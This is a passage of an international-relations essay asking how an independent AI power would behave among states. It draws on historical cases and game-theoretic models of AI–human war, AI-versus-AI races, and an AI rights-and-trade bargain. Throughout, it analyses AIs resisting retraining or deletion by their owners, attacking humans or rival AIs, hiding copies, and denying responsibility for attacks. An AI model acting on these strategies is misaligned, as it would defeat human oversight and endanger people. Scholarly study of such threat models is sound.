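Inherited habits would also make the AI's conduct harder to interpret, since *Instrumental succession* allows that even the self-preserving behaviour reported in existing AI may be mimicry. Waltz's theory would have better support if the AI armed when its rivals could exploit weakness and stopped when they could not. Even that would not be decisive, because the AI could have learned this pattern from what people have written about when states arm and when they relax.

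### Conforming for advantage

In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty to constrain the risk*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) want to deliberately use social pressure on a superintelligence. They fear that one might go to war, for a state or for itself. They propose a treaty in which states would renounce war with one another and take their complaints to the United Nations. It would come into force once 40 countries had ratified it, and a separate convention would ban cyberweapons and superintelligent weapons. They suggest that a superintelligence might support the treaty and even sign it.

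Their reasoning comes from Giovanni Mantilla's study of why Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. Mantilla found in declassified archives that both governments weighed their interests but also cared about their standing. American officials worried about "the court of public opinion", and British officials thought a civilised state should take the lead. Mantilla calls this mixture of motives conforming instrumentalism.

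An AI about as strong as a great power could well have the self-interested motive. Carayannis and Draper want the treaty to prevent a pre-emptive war against a superintelligence that means no harm, and an AI that trusted the treaty to do this would need fewer weapons. The AI would also need suppliers and allies that believed its promises.

The concern for standing is less likely to carry over to an AI. British officials already thought of their country as one of a group of civilised states and did not want it to become an outcast. An AI might have picked up a similar concern from human writing, but it would not belong to such a group unless states admitted it. Britain and the United States had also helped to write the Conventions, whereas the AI would be accepting other people's rules. Those rules would include a ban on superintelligent weapons, which governments could easily decide applied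 to a superintelligence with a fleet of armed drones.

If only self-interest remained, the AI would behave well only as long as doing so served its interests. Suppose it could gain 10 by breaking the treaty, but the other powers could make it lose 30 in return. It would comply. If it later grew so strong that they could make it lose only 5, it would have reason to break the treaty, and its years of compliance would have given them little evidence of when that would happen. Carayannis and Draper report an argument that an AI is most likely to cooperate with people in the early stages of its development.

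Some legal scholars think states treat the laws of war in the same way, signing for convenience and ignoring them when compliance becomes too burdensome. But a state's rivals can usually watch its power grow over decades and adjust. The treaty would therefore work best on an AI that other powers could still punish, though Waltz would expect such an AI to learn some restraint even without a treaty. Carayannis and Draper have most reason to fear an AI that has outgrown all other powers, and the treaty would be least effective against that kind.

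## What happened when unlike units shared a system in the past

No state has dealt with an independent AI, but states have shared the world with leagues of towns, trading companies that owned armies, and a revolutionary government that expected to abolish states. These cases are the closest we have to a test of whether a common system makes unlike units alike. A unit may start to behave like its neighbours while keeping its old organisation and aims, or it may reorganise itself to resemble them. Waltz's theory depends mainly on the change in behaviour.

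### Soviet Russia

The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in November 1917, are Waltz's own example of socialization. Their government taxed, made laws and soon had an army, so it passed both the autonomy test and the task test. It differed from other states in its aims. The Bolsheviks thought workers everywhere would soon overthrow their rulers, and saw little point in conventional diplomacy in the meantime. Leon Trotsky, their first foreign minister, expected to issue some revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. The new government published the tsar's secret treaties and refused to pay his foreign debts. In 1919 it founded the Communist International, or Comintern, to organise revolutions abroad.

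Other powers punished this behaviour quickly. Russia was still at war with Germany, and in February 1918 Trotsky announced that it would stop fighting without signing a peace. The German army advanced, and three weeks after the announcement the Bolsheviks signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, in which they gave up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces. Britain, France, Japan and the United States then sent troops to Russia during its civil war. By 1921 the country badly needed trade and credit, and the government signed a trade agreement with Britain in which it promised to stop hostile propaganda.

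In April 1922 Soviet diplomats attended a conference at Genoa on rebuilding Europe's economy. Waltz quotes Lenin's parting advice to the foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, to "avoid big words". Chicherin, a nobleman who had worked in the tsar's foreign ministry, spoke politely in French and English. He then signed a separate treaty with Germany at nearby Rapallo, in which the two countries restored diplomatic relations and dropped their financial claims on each other. German governments had crushed communist uprisings in 1919 and 1921, but both countries were outcasts, and each gained a partner against Britain and France. In Waltz's view, the Bolsheviks had learned to practise conventional diplomacy within five years because staying out of it was too dangerous.

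The Soviets may also have already known how to practise power politics. Robert Cutler argues that Soviet diplomacy adapted lessons from imperial Russia, where the balance-of-power tradition meant alliance with Germany. The same tradition lay behind both Rapallo and the 1939 pact between Hitler and Stalin. Chicherin's career fits this account, since he had learned diplomacy under the old regime. Cutler also thinks Soviet motives were too mixed for any single factor to explain. Like the Indian diplomats of 1947, the Soviet government inherited some of its conventional conduct, although pressure from its rivals helps explain why it chose to use that inheritance.

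The Soviet Union kept its revolutionary aims. In October 1923, eighteen months after Rapallo, the Comintern tried to start a revolution in Germany with Soviet money and advisers. The organisers called it off at the last moment, but communists in Hamburg went ahead and fought the police for about two days. Meanwhile, the Soviet foreign ministry maintained normal relations with the German government, and the two countries' armies secretly worked together on weapons that the peace treaty banned Germany from having.

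David Armstrong's *Revolution and World Order* (1993) describes how the Soviet state adopted the conventions of diplomacy while keeping a revolutionary policy. Stephen Walt argues similarly in *Revolution and War* (1996) that outside pressure moderated what Soviet leaders did, but that they postponed world revolution without giving it up. The revolutionary policy hurt Soviet diplomacy. Britain broke off relations in 1927, partly over Soviet subversion, and the United States withheld recognition until 1933. The Comintern survived until 1943, when Stalin dissolved it to reassure his wartime allies.

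Waltz could accept all of this, because he predicts conduct, not belief. But communist aims affected Soviet conduct again once the country was stronger. After 1945 its army held most of eastern Europe, and Moscow installed communist governments there. A tsar might have wanted the same buffer against Germany, but he is very unlikely to have nationalised the factories. Soviet diplomatic manners changed in about five years, but the commitment to communism lasted until the late 1980s. Chicherin's behaviour at Genoa in 1922 was good evidence that the Bolsheviks were weak, but it gave little indication of what they would do with more power.

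### Feudal Europe

The Soviet Union was a state, whereas in feudal Europe kings, bishops, castle-holders and towns often had different kinds of authority over the same land and people. In *Feudal Europe, 800–1300*, Fischer (1992) used this period to test an argument against realism. The scholars he calls critical theorists hold that all social reality changes through history, and that people's shared understandings and values produce matching practices. If they are right, power politics is specific to a particular age, and medieval Europeans, who thought about authority differently from modern statesmen, should also have acted differently.

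Fischer agreed that medieval people talked about politics in their own way, stressing Christian unity, lawfulness and cooperation between groups with different duties. But he found their conduct familiar. Lords tried to win exclusive control of territory, relied on their own arms, formed alliances, balanced against strong neighbours and settled disputes by force. Fulk Nerra, count of Anjou around the year 1000, fits this description well. He built castles around Tours, which belonged to his rival the count of Blois, and his son took the city in 1044.

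Rodney Bruce Hall and Friedrich Kratochwil replied in 1993 that Fischer had misread other scholars and misused history. Fischer defended his choice of cases and the accuracy of his citations. The underlying disagreement is about what a medieval war was. The Austrian historian Otto Brunner had argued in 1939 that a feud was a lawful way of pursuing a right when no court would enforce it. Feuds had rules, and an imperial law of 1186 required three days' notice before an attack. Two lords fighting over a mill under such rules were in some ways more like neighbours suing each other than like Germany and Russia in 1914.

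Often the same event supports both readings. In 1214 King John of England, the emperor Otto IV and the count of Flanders combined against Philip II of France, whose power had grown quickly since he took Normandy from John ten years earlier. This looks like balancing, but the count was also Philip's vassal, and after Philip won the battle of Bouvines, he imprisoned the count for twelve years as a rebel.

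Medieval popes are harder still to classify, because much of their power came from what other people believed. In 1076 Gregory VII excommunicated the German king Henry IV and released his subjects from their oaths to him. Henry's nobles threatened to replace him, and in January 1077 he crossed the Alps to beg forgiveness at Canossa, though no army had forced him to go. Seven years later, with his position at home restored, Henry took Rome with an army and installed a pope of his own, and belief in Gregory's authority was not enough to stop him.

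If Fischer is right, very different units compete in similar ways when nobody rules them, and an AI's strangeness would matter little as long as it wanted security. Hall and Kratochwil argue instead that medieval conduct depended on rules and beliefs the participants shared. If so, we could predict little about how an AI would act from anarchy alone. The surviving records may never settle the matter, because monks wrote many of them and had their own reasons to complain about violent lords and praise law-abiding ones.

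Teschke (2009) offers a third explanation, accepting that the medieval system was violent but tracing the violence to property. *Geopolitical Relations in the European Middle Ages* describes constant military rivalry among lords over territory and labour. Lords lived on what they could take from peasants by force, so they struggled with the peasants over how much they could take, with one another over land, and together against outside powers. For Teschke, the medieval system arose directly from these property relations. An AI that supported itself by selling software would not depend on taking income by force, so it might have much less reason to conquer anyone.

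But units that lived mainly by trade fought too. Venice and Genoa fought four wars with each other between 1256 and 1381, mostly over trade routes and ports in the eastern Mediterranean. Teschke's account may explain why feudal lords fought over land in particular, but a unit with a different income might still fight over whatever that income depended on.

### The Hanseatic League and the Italian city-states

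By about 1300, trade had enriched several new kinds of political organisation in Europe. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, compares three of them. The sovereign territorial state, as in France and England, had a single highest authority within fixed borders. City-states such as Venice and Florence also had borders, but the towns they had absorbed kept much of their autonomy and often disliked their rulers. The Hanseatic League, or Hansa, was an association of 160 to 200 mostly German towns that dominated northern trade. It had no borders and no clear ruler. Spruyt asks why states had pulled well ahead of the other two by about 1650.

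The city-states and city-leagues that lost out to sovereign states had not always been weaker. In the middle of the fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland territories had 60 per cent more revenue than France. By some estimates, Genoa could raise 40,000 men in 1295, whereas the French standing army had about 14,000 a century and a half later. The Hansa often waged war on Denmark, England, Holland and Sweden.

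Spruyt's explanation begins with efficiency. A merchant in feudal France had to deal with coins from roughly three hundred mints, and with local courts and measures that changed from one lordship to the next. French kings had cut the number of mints to about thirty by the early fourteenth century. This benefited the kings because richer merchants paid more tax, which funded armies. In the Hansa, each town profited from its own measures and distrusted the others' plans for common ones. The towns also tried to leave the fighting to one another. Some Saxon members were slow to help Lübeck and its neighbours against Denmark, and the league once briefly expelled Lübeck itself for failing to act with the other members.

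States were also easier to deal with. When the Hansa made peace with England in 1437, its Prussian towns refused to sign, yet the league demanded that they enjoy the concessions England had made. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of member towns to know which ships could claim Hanseatic privileges. The league refused, partly because it feared that England would use the list to tempt towns away one at a time. When England complained of piracy, the league replied that it had no control over individual towns. A king could promise that his subjects would keep a treaty, and he could usually make them do so.

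At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the Hansa, though they accepted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as participants in their own right. Since each of these cities was weaker than the league, Spruyt concludes that the princes objected to the league's form of organisation. He uses Waltz's vocabulary to say that the Hansa "was not a like type". City-states had borders and could speak for their territory, so other rulers accepted them even as the city-states fell behind economically.

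Finally, people imitated the states or joined them. German princes copied the states' administration and law, and in the eighteenth century some Italian rulers took Frederick the Great of Prussia and Catherine the Great of Russia as their models. Hanseatic towns moved to the protection of a territorial ruler or declared themselves independent. The Hansa itself never became a state; it lost its members and held its last general assembly in 1669. Venice and Genoa lasted until Napoleon's time.

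Realists usually give war a larger role, arguing that states were bigger and could crush their rivals. Spruyt answers that size is a poor predictor of success. The Dutch Republic was a leading power of the seventeenth century with roughly 1.5 million people, about as many as Venice and its territories. England held its own against France with 40 per cent of the French population. No single defeat ended the Hansa, and tiny German principalities lasted into the nineteenth century, which would be hard to explain if only the strong survived.

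The survival of small units is less of a problem for realism than Spruyt supposes. When Sweden besieged Bremen in 1666, Brandenburg, Denmark and the Dutch Republic, among others, took the town's side because they did not want Sweden to control the mouth of the Weser, and Sweden withdrew. Recognition probably helped Bremen, but rivalry among its neighbours did too.

Spruyt also concedes that excluding the Hansa in its prime would have been difficult. The princes turned it away when it was already in decline, so its weakness may have mattered as much as its lack of borders. He does not treat the state's victory as inevitable or the best possible outcome, and he accepts that changing trade routes, better ships and migrating herring contributed to the decline of the state's rivals.

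Even with these qualifications, Spruyt's account is a problem for Waltz. Waltz expects competition and copying, and Spruyt finds plenty of both, but Spruyt adds that the dominant type of unit determines who counts as an international actor. Piracy, for example, had long been a legitimate tool of policy, but states later suppressed it because pirates were neither governments nor clearly under one. Governments could likewise decide that an AI was a criminal enterprise on their territory, in which case they would treat an attack on it as police work.

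### Company-states in the Indian Ocean

From the early seventeenth century, several European governments chartered companies that both traded and ruled. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, call them company-states. Outside Europe, they were for a long time more successful than sovereign states. Merchants and investors owned them, and boards of directors ran them for profit. Their charters allowed them to collect taxes, mint coins, try criminals, raise forces and make war or peace with non-European rulers. The English East India Company eventually ruled a fifth of the world's people.

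Distance explains much of the companies' success. A letter from London to Calcutta could take six months, and seventeenth-century kings had neither the money nor the means to supervise officials so far away. A company could raise capital that investors were willing to leave in place for years, and it let its agents overseas make many decisions themselves. The French, Portuguese and Danish monarchies tried to copy this model, but Phillips and Sharman report that the attempts failed because the monarchs would not leave management alone or even keep investors' money safe.

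The English East India Company operated in India for a century and a half alongside the Mughal empire, which was far stronger on land. The company went to war with the Mughals in 1686 and lost. In 1690 its envoys had to beg the emperor Aurangzeb for pardon and pay a large fine, and for decades afterwards the company got what it wanted mainly by petition. In 1717, for instance, a later emperor let it trade in Bengal free of customs duties in return for 3,000 rupees a year.

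The company's army won control of Bengal at the battle of Plassey in 1757. Eight years later the emperor, by then much weaker, appointed the company his revenue collector there. A business with shareholders in London now taxed about twenty million Indians under a British royal charter and as an official of the emperor, which makes it hard to say which of Waltz's categories it belonged in.

Companies, empires, sultanates and kingdoms had by then shared the Indian Ocean for more than 160 years, and they continued to do so into the nineteenth century. Phillips and Sharman (2015), in *Reconfiguring diversity in the age of empire, 1750–1900*, give three reasons why these units did not become alike. First, Europeans and local rulers had different but compatible goals. The Mughals, for example, drew their income mostly from land, while the companies cared most about ports and sea routes. Second,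 both sides were used to divided and overlapping authority, so a Mughal official would not have found it absurd for a company to hold some of a ruler's powers. Third, the newcomers improvised ways of fitting into local practice, as the English company did when it accepted the emperor's title of revenue collector.

A realist can reply that the units stayed different because they were not competing hard enough. Waltz's mechanism works on actors in close contact, and a European king could do little to Aurangzeb. *International Order in Diversity*, which contains that chapter, acknowledges that older theories offer explanations of this kind. Diversity may last because power is hard to project over long distances, or because units specialise economically. The companies did badly once distance mattered less. Phillips and Sharman themselves attribute the companies' decline from the late eighteenth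 century to sharper geopolitical competition, which raised military costs at the expense of trade. European governments could by then also send their own forces across the world and no longer needed companies to do it for them.

The English company's history fits this reply closely. Conquest brought it courts, tax offices and a large army to pay for, and it struggled to govern millions of people at a profit. By 1772 it was close to bankruptcy. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to supervise it, and in 1784 Parliament set up a government board to oversee it. From 1833 the company no longer traded and only governed. It took on most of the tasks of a state just as it was losing its independence, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857 the Crown took over its territories.

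Indian rulers adapted too. In the late eighteenth century, Haidar Ali and Tipu Sultan of Mysore faced the company, the Marathas and Hyderabad at close quarters. They hired French officers, drilled their infantry in the European manner and tightened tax collection. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* applies a model of war and state centralisation to Mysore as a high-density environment and to the Oyo Empire in West Africa as a low-density one. Mysore did roughly what Waltz would expect of a threatened state, but the company and its allies conquered it in 1799.

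Realists can also doubt whether the companies were ever independent units, since the government granted the English company's charter and could change or revoke it. Phillips and Sharman agree with historians who stress the companies' autonomy and reject the older view that they were extensions of their home states. Both views are partly right. In the seventeenth century, distance made close supervision impossible regardless of the charter's terms. By 1784 Parliament had the motive and the means to use its authority, much as Waltz expected of states confronted with powerful corporations.

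The realist reply therefore explains the end of the company-states well. It is less good at explaining the long period before that, when the companies fought wars, governed cities and made treaties without either disappearing or becoming ordinary states. Sovereign states did not immediately replace them, either. Phillips and Sharman deny that the region simply repeated Europe's convergence on the sovereign state 250 years late. In India, company rule gave way to a British empire that contained more than five hundred princely states, each with its own ruler and its own agreement with the Crown. Most of the peoples around the Indian Ocean got sovereign states only after 1945. A theory can correctly predict where a system will end up and still predict its first two or three centuries poorly.

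### How far the cases apply to an AI

All of these units consisted of people, and much of what happened to them resulted from people changing sides. Towns deserted the Hansa, and princes hired administrators who knew how states worked. Spruyt suggests that competition among states limited how badly rulers could treat their subjects, who could leave, as the Protestant Huguenots left France. The coastal AI has no subjects who could leave. Its copies could desert it only if they had aims of their own, and they might be much harder for outsiders to win over than Hanseatic merchants were.

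Such an AI might be better than the Hansa at keeping promises, since one decision would bind every copy. But other powers would still want to know which systems the promise covered. An AI with good reason to fear attack would hide some of its copies, which would make it safer but also a worse partner. It would be in the same position as the Hansa when the English asked for a list of its towns. If an unidentified system broke into a bank in Frankfurt, the AI could deny responsibility, and Germany would have no way to check.

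Generational change helped weaken Soviet aims. By the late 1980s the men who had made the revolution were long dead, and Mikhail Gorbachev, born in 1931, had no memory of it. An AI's aims need not weaken in this way. They could last as long as its hardware, or change in a week of retraining. We therefore can't use the seventy years that Soviet aims lasted to estimate how long an AI's would last. But Soviet manners did differ from Soviet aims, which is a reason to be careful about trusting an AI's good manners.

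All the historical units also needed land and food, directly or through trade. An AI would instead need electricity, cooling and chips. The Mughals and the English company got along partly because one wanted land revenue and the other wanted trade, whereas states and an AI would want many of the same power stations and chip factories. This makes the Indian Ocean a less reassuring precedent. Trade might still reconcile states and an AI, since the company paid for Indian cloth with silver that Indian rulers wanted, and an AI could pay for electricity with software or research. But if it took so much electricity that a country's factories had to close, its payments might not be enough to keep the peace.

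The largest difference between these cases and that of an autonomous AI is speed. States took about 350 years to outdo the leagues and city-states, and Parliament took 85 years to go from supervising the East India Company to replacing it. Even the Bolsheviks had four years to learn between Brest-Litovsk and Genoa. A government that gave an AI a charter might have to decide within months whether to revoke it, before knowing much about how the AI would use its power. An AI that thought quickly might learn from its rivals much faster than the Bolsheviks did, but Spruyt's slow competition between forms of organisation depended on generations of taxes, wars and trade.

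Governments can exclude a unit much faster by refusing to recognise it than by waiting for it to lose a war or run out of money. A group of them could refuse to deal with an AI within days of its appearance. The princes at Westphalia could turn the Hansa away because it was already weak, and governments would find it easiest to exclude an AI before anyone depended on it for electricity or defence.

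## Formal models of conflict between AI systems and humans

The leagues, companies and revolutionaries of the past differed from ordinary states in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. A formal model lets us change one feature of a unit and keep the rest the same. If the result depends only on each side's strength and what it would lose by fighting, an AI's makeup matters as little as Waltz thought a state's did. Its makeup matters a good deal if the result changes because the AI has no cities or can prove what it will do next year.

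### The bargaining model of war

War destroys things that both sides want, so the two sides would usually do better to estimate what each could expect from a war and divide the resources accordingly, without fighting. James Fearon built a model in 1995 to explain why wars happen anyway, and *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein 2025) applies it to people and AI.

Suppose an AI and a government both want a pot of resources, such as chips and power stations, worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI wins the pot with probability $p$, but the war destroys a share $d$ of it. War is then worth $p(1-d)$ to the AI and $(1-p)(1-d)$ to the government. Both prefer a deal that gives the AI a share $x$ if

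$$p(1-d) < x < 1-(1-p)(1-d)$$

If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of the pot, war is worth 0.4 to each. The AI will accept any share above 0.4, and the government will concede anything below 0.6. The gap between these limits always equals $d$, the fraction that war destroys, so some deal is available however strong the AI is, as long as the two sides agree about its chances. The result does not depend on whether the AI has citizens or collects taxes.

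The range of deals that both sides prefer to war can vanish if they disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of a pot worth 1, the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the government thinks its own chance is 70 per cent. The AI then wants at least 0.64 and the government at least 0.56, which adds up to 1.2, more than there is to divide. With a smaller disagreement, the two sides can still settle, as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 125 per cent. For example, each could believe it had a 60 per cent chance and still prefer a deal.

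Goldstein expects large disagreements between people and AIs. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test cannot be translated into its chance of winning a war, and there are no past wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Some weapons would work on only one side. Germs, for example, do not harm computers. Developers also know little about how a trained AI will pursue its goals, and it may behave differently in conditions it never met in training.

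All this could make the odds equally unclear to both sides without making them disagree. Goldstein answers that an AI and a government might draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that many people may assume an AI can never be more than a docile tool. A government certain of victory would insist on 0.8 of the pot. The AI would accept the remaining 0.2 only if it put its chances of winning at 25 per cent or less. Each side would also have reason to exaggerate its strength, and bluffs are harder to detect when nobody knows what is normal.

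The AI's internal makeup matters here because it affects what each side believes, but it and humans are playing the same game that states play. States misjudge one another too, as the United States did when it backed the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, war games and more research into how AI systems work internally. Governments could do much of this with systems they controlled, but an independent AI could refuse to be tested, as states have refused weapons inspectors.

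### Shifts in power

Even if both sides agree on their current chances of winning a war, they may fail to settle because those chances are about to change. Suppose one pot worth 1 is available this year and another next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both, less a fifth of their value. The government has a 90 per cent chance of winning now but will have only a 10 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to the government.

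If the government waits, the AI can expect 0.72 from a war next year, so it will offer the government at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave up the whole of this year's pot, the government would get only 1.28 in total, which is less than it would get by attacking now. The AI could promise to be more generous next year, but nobody could make it keep the promise. If the government's chance of winning were to fall only to 70 per cent, it could count on at least 0.56 next year whatever the AI promised, and they could reach a deal.

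Realists have long applied this reasoning to states. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it expected Russia to grow stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 before Iraq could build a weapon. Goldstein thinks AI differs from states in how far and how fast its power might grow. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI can increasingly help improve AI. Fearon argued that rational rivals can often bargain through a gradual shift in power, so a sudden jump in ability would be more dangerous than steady growth.

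The chance of victory depends on the capabilities of both sides. If a government had its own AI systems and they improved at about the same rate as an independent AI, its chance of winning might fall only slightly. The chance would change most if the independent AI improved and everyone else did not, which is what one assumes by treating "AI" as one side and "humanity" as the other.

Some deals would change the balance of power. People might ask an AI to accept an off switch, which would weaken it in every later dispute. An AI might ask for a limited right to improve itself, and even limited improvement would make it stronger. Goldstein compares such bargains to disputes over strategic territory like the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage. Disarmament treaties raise a similar difficulty for states, although no state has an off switch.

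### Civilians, cities and borders

Goldstein's third cause of war concerns how far a war would escalate. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can form such expectations without talking, because some stopping places, which he called focal points, are obvious to both. Examples include a shoreline, since an army either crosses the water or does not, and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. In the Korean War, the United States and China fought each other in Korea but did not invade each other's territory. Such limits work best when each side can retaliate in kind. A government has more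 reason to spare enemy cities if it has cities that the enemy could attack in return.

An AI may have no cities, and if any copy of it can fight, it may have no civilians either. People would then have little to offer in return for the safety of their own civilians. The AI's data centres might be inside human cities, so a government could not attack the AI without killing people. Distance makes it harder for one country to attack another, but it might give little protection against an opponent that worked through the internet.

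This argument is in tension with an earlier passage where Goldstein places his analysis in the realist tradition and says that the structure of the agents "will matter less than the structures of the game they are playing". He is explaining there why his analysis should cover a single superintelligence, a swarm of copies or a government of different AIs, so he may mean only that how the AI side organises itself makes little difference. But whether an AI has civilians also depends on what kind of agent it is, and if Goldstein is right about focal points, having civilians or not could determine whether a war stays limited. There is no obvious way to account for this in Waltz's theory, which does not cover whether units have anything comparable to lose.

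The lack of focal points is a better reason to think a war would be terrible than to think it is likely. If both sides expected a war to destroy 60 per cent of the pot instead of 20, the range of deals they would both accept in the equal case would widen from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.8. Nuclear weapons are supposed to discourage war in a similar way. But a side that destroyed its enemy completely would never have to bargain with it again, which could make an unlimited war more tempting.

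### The proposal for an AI state

Goldstein suggests deliberately creating the missing symmetries. Developers could separate civilian AIs from military ones, or give AIs physical bodies. Governments could publish what the physicist Leo Szilard in 1955 called "price lists", naming the computer cluster they would destroy in return for the destruction of each human city. They could also give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to recognise.

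A territory would make an AI more like a state, but the AI would still not pass the task test if it had nobody there to govern. Goldstein also imagines AIs forming their own government. They might begin with strikes against the companies that employ them, then pay jointly for research, set up police forces and finally tax other AIs. Such a government, with AIs as its subjects, would come close to passing both tests.

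The plan for a territory has a weakness under Goldstein's own account of power shifts. It would give a growing power a secure base, so governments that feared its growth would have reason to attack before it moved in. He also thinks AIs may not care much about land, and if they don't, the threat of losing some would not restrain them. Antarctica would also be a difficult site because seven countries claim parts of it and a treaty bans military bases there.

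Goldstein also proposes a democratic government for the AI state, because democracies have rarely fought one another. Alternatively, existing states could make AIs citizens, so that they felt loyal to those states and had less reason to form their own. The first proposal would create a new unit, which the second tries to prevent. The democratic peace is a finding about human voters, many of whom would have to fight or pay for a war, and it may not hold for AI voters who can restore themselves from copies.

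### Races between two AIs

Structural realists usually take the number of great powers as given. In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem* (2023), Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to work out whether one powerful AI would survive or several. They consider two AIs that seek power, one of which starts developing before the other. The leader prevents the other from ever becoming a rival if

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag time} + \text{defence time}$$

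Attack time is how long an AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack, and defence time is how long it needs to protect itself. Lag time is how far the second AI is behind the first. In one example, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. If the units are days, the first AI can attack on day 100, one day before the second AI's defence would be ready. If a shortage of resources made both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack would come on day 150 and the second AI's defence would be ready on day 126, so both AIs would survive.

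In the model, both AIs take the same time to become dangerous, so that time does not affect the result. Slow development therefore does not guarantee that there will be several AIs.

The simple version of the model makes eight assumptions:

- There are only two AIs.
- The leader can only attack or pursue other goals, and the follower can only defend or pursue other goals.
- The leader attacks, and the follower defends, as soon as it can.
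- Each knows whether it is ahead.
- An attack always succeeds against an AI without a finished defence and always fails otherwise.
- There is only one round.
- Neither AI knows what the other has decided.
- They cannot settle by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then relax some of these assumptions. If the leader can choose whether to attack, the result depends on what it would lose by failing. If it values victory at 10, peace at 6 and a failed attack at 2, it should attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above one half. If a failed attack were no worse than peace, any chance of success would be enough. Letting both AIs choose between attack and defence changes little. Uncertainty about who is ahead makes each AI more inclined to defend. A larger number of AIs has the same effect, because an attacker would have to defeat all the others and might itself be under attack.

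The result depends heavily on the assumption that attack is automatic. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. One reason was that it had few bombs at first and could not have been sure of winning quickly, and another was that many Americans would have been appalled by such an attack. An AI might lack the second reason, so its values could change the outcome of a race even if all the times in the formula stayed the same.

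Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each had a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single one would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large group would. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But a long war among the AIs could kill people who had no part in it. Waltz's worries about miscalculation among several great powers also apply to several superintelligences.

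They doubt that the model fits a conflict between AIs and humans. The model draws on computer security, where one successful attack might permanently disable an opponent, while defeating humanity would probably look more like a conventional war. There is also no obvious lag time for humans, who existed before either AI.

### Trade and legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with an AI that the law treats as property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the company has reason to retrain it or replace it, and the law is on the company's side. The AI has reason to resist. They model the conflict as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other:

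| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The model is a prisoner's dilemma between people and an AI, in which each side can attack or hold back. If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would be better off if both held back.

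A law against deleting AIs might not help. To make obedience worthwhile, the law would have to leave an exploited AI with more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. People would also need to keep more than 3,000, or they would have no reason to exploit the AI. Both conditions can be met if people start with 5,000, but not if they start with 3,999. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that each side gains by dealing with the other. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time.

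In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but trade can continue, whereas a successful attack happens once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein ignore that people often value later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including this would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That holds only if both sides are patient. If each trade counted for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000. An AI might be more patient than a government facing an election, or less patient if it expected an attack soon.

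Trade does not remove the danger altogether. In the new game, each side should trade if it expects the other to trade and attack if it expects an attack. If long-run trade were worth 10,000 to each side, a side should trade if it thought the other was more than one-sixth likely to trade. If trade were worth only 6,000, that probability would have to be above one half. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a game with a similar structure, in which people decide whether to trust an AI or strike first, and the AI decides whether to cooperate or fight. Peace is possible only if the AI has no incentive to confront people, and expecting a human attack can give it one.

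Salib and Goldstein rely on courts to enforce the contracts they propose. They answer realists by pointing out that AI companies, judges and police do not live in anarchy. This is a fair answer for an AI inside the United States, but no court could enforce a judgment against an independent AI as strong as a great power. Salib and Goldstein accept that even a contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because whoever won the conflict could destroy the court.

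Small trades could still continue without a court. In Salib and Goldstein's payoffs for a trade without a contract, a side gets 5 by cheating, 3 if both trade honestly, and 1 if there is no trade. If the victim of cheating refuses to trade again, cheating brings no net gain as long as each trade has at least an even chance of being followed by another. States and an independent AI could therefore trade under anarchy, much as states do with one another. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

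### If AIs came to own nearly everything

An AI that could own property, work without rest and copy itself might eventually own almost everything. Human workers could also become useless to it, which would remove the reason for peace with humans.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people could remain useful even if AIs were better at every job. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do them, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might similarly pay people to look after its computers, so that it could use all its chips for mathematics. People might own a small share of the world's wealth and still be much richer than they are now.

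The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. People don't need chips to survive, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. If it were short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to take their energy and do the work itself. Salib and Goldstein accept this. An AI that could build more chips and robots whenever it needed them might have little use for human workers in either case.

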